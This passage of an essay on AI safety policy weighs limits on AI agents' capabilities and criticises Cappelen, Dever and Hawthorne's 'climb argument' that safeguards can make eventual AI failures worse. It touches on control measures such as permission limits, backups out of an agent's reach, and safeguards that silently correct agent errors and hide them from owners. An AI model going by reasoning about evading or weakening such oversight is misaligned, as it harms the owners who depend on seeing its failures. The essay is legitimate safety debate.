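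He is right that the two go together, but he overstates it when he writes that anything less would be worse than useless. Companies already get a lot of work out of agents that can only change the files in one folder. And an AI that could do irreparable damage with one decision has to meet a higher standard than the "almost always" that is good enough for a waiter. Keeping AI weak is commercially difficult because each extra ability makes a model more valuable to customers, so the pressure to raise a limit will probably be strongest when the next step is most dangerous.

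### The climb argument

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safeguards can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, but it will help her climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

The argument about AI has four premises:

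1. A safety failure will certainly happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. With safeguards, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

If the damage an AI failure would do doubles every year, safeguards that delay the failure also make it worse. A failure after two years would do 4 units of damage, while one after six years would do 64. By "failure", Cappelen and colleagues mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to ordinary precautions, such as labelling medicines in a hospital, because the medicines don't grow stronger over time.

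The argument doesn't count against keeping AI weak. A limit on capability stops AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise is false for as long as the limit holds. If anything, the argument supports such limits, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence. OpenAI's proposal would hold AI at one level of capability until developers had safeguards and then let it advance, so the argument could still apply to the second stage. If the safeguards only delayed a failure, AI would be more powerful when it failed and could do more harm.

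Optimists reject the first premise. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%, and in the long run a disaster is practically certain. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens is only about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety has to improve faster than danger grows. If the damage a disaster would do doubles each year while its chance halves, the expected damage is the same every year, so the total keeps growing without limit.

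They doubt that safety can improve that fast. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, such as the engineer who has to switch off the power. Near-perfect safety takes great precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard every time, while causing damage takes none. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, one brief lapse would be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to worry, but they fall well short of showing that failure is certain. Airlines have made crashes much rarer even as aircraft grew larger, though one aircraft can kill only a limited number of people, and AI may have no such limit.

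Another reply is to use safeguards that limit the damage when AI fails, such as backups that an agent can't reach. This challenges the second premise, because a more powerful AI's failures would no longer have to be worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary safeguards of this kind are useful, but answer that none can bring back the dead and that people who trust them may build more powerful AI sooner. They also concede that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the damage, and that these could be a great idea.

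Looking only at the first failure can also be a mistake. In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that the case of AI is less clear, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters are inevitable, and an early one might frighten people into preventing them.

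The best reply is that people learn when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this reply, in which a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a harmless slip. They answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. But this treats the climbs as separate, when a climber who learns from one fall will climb differently the next time. Their definition of failure also leaves out small falls, which people can learn from too. Cursor's staff learned from broken requests, and Waymo learned from one car on a flooded road, without anything close to 10,000 deaths.

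Some safeguards hide small failures, while others only limit the damage. When a program silently corrects an agent's errors, the owner sees a clean record and has a reason to widen the agent's permissions. With a backup, the owner finds out about the error and can still recover the lost files.
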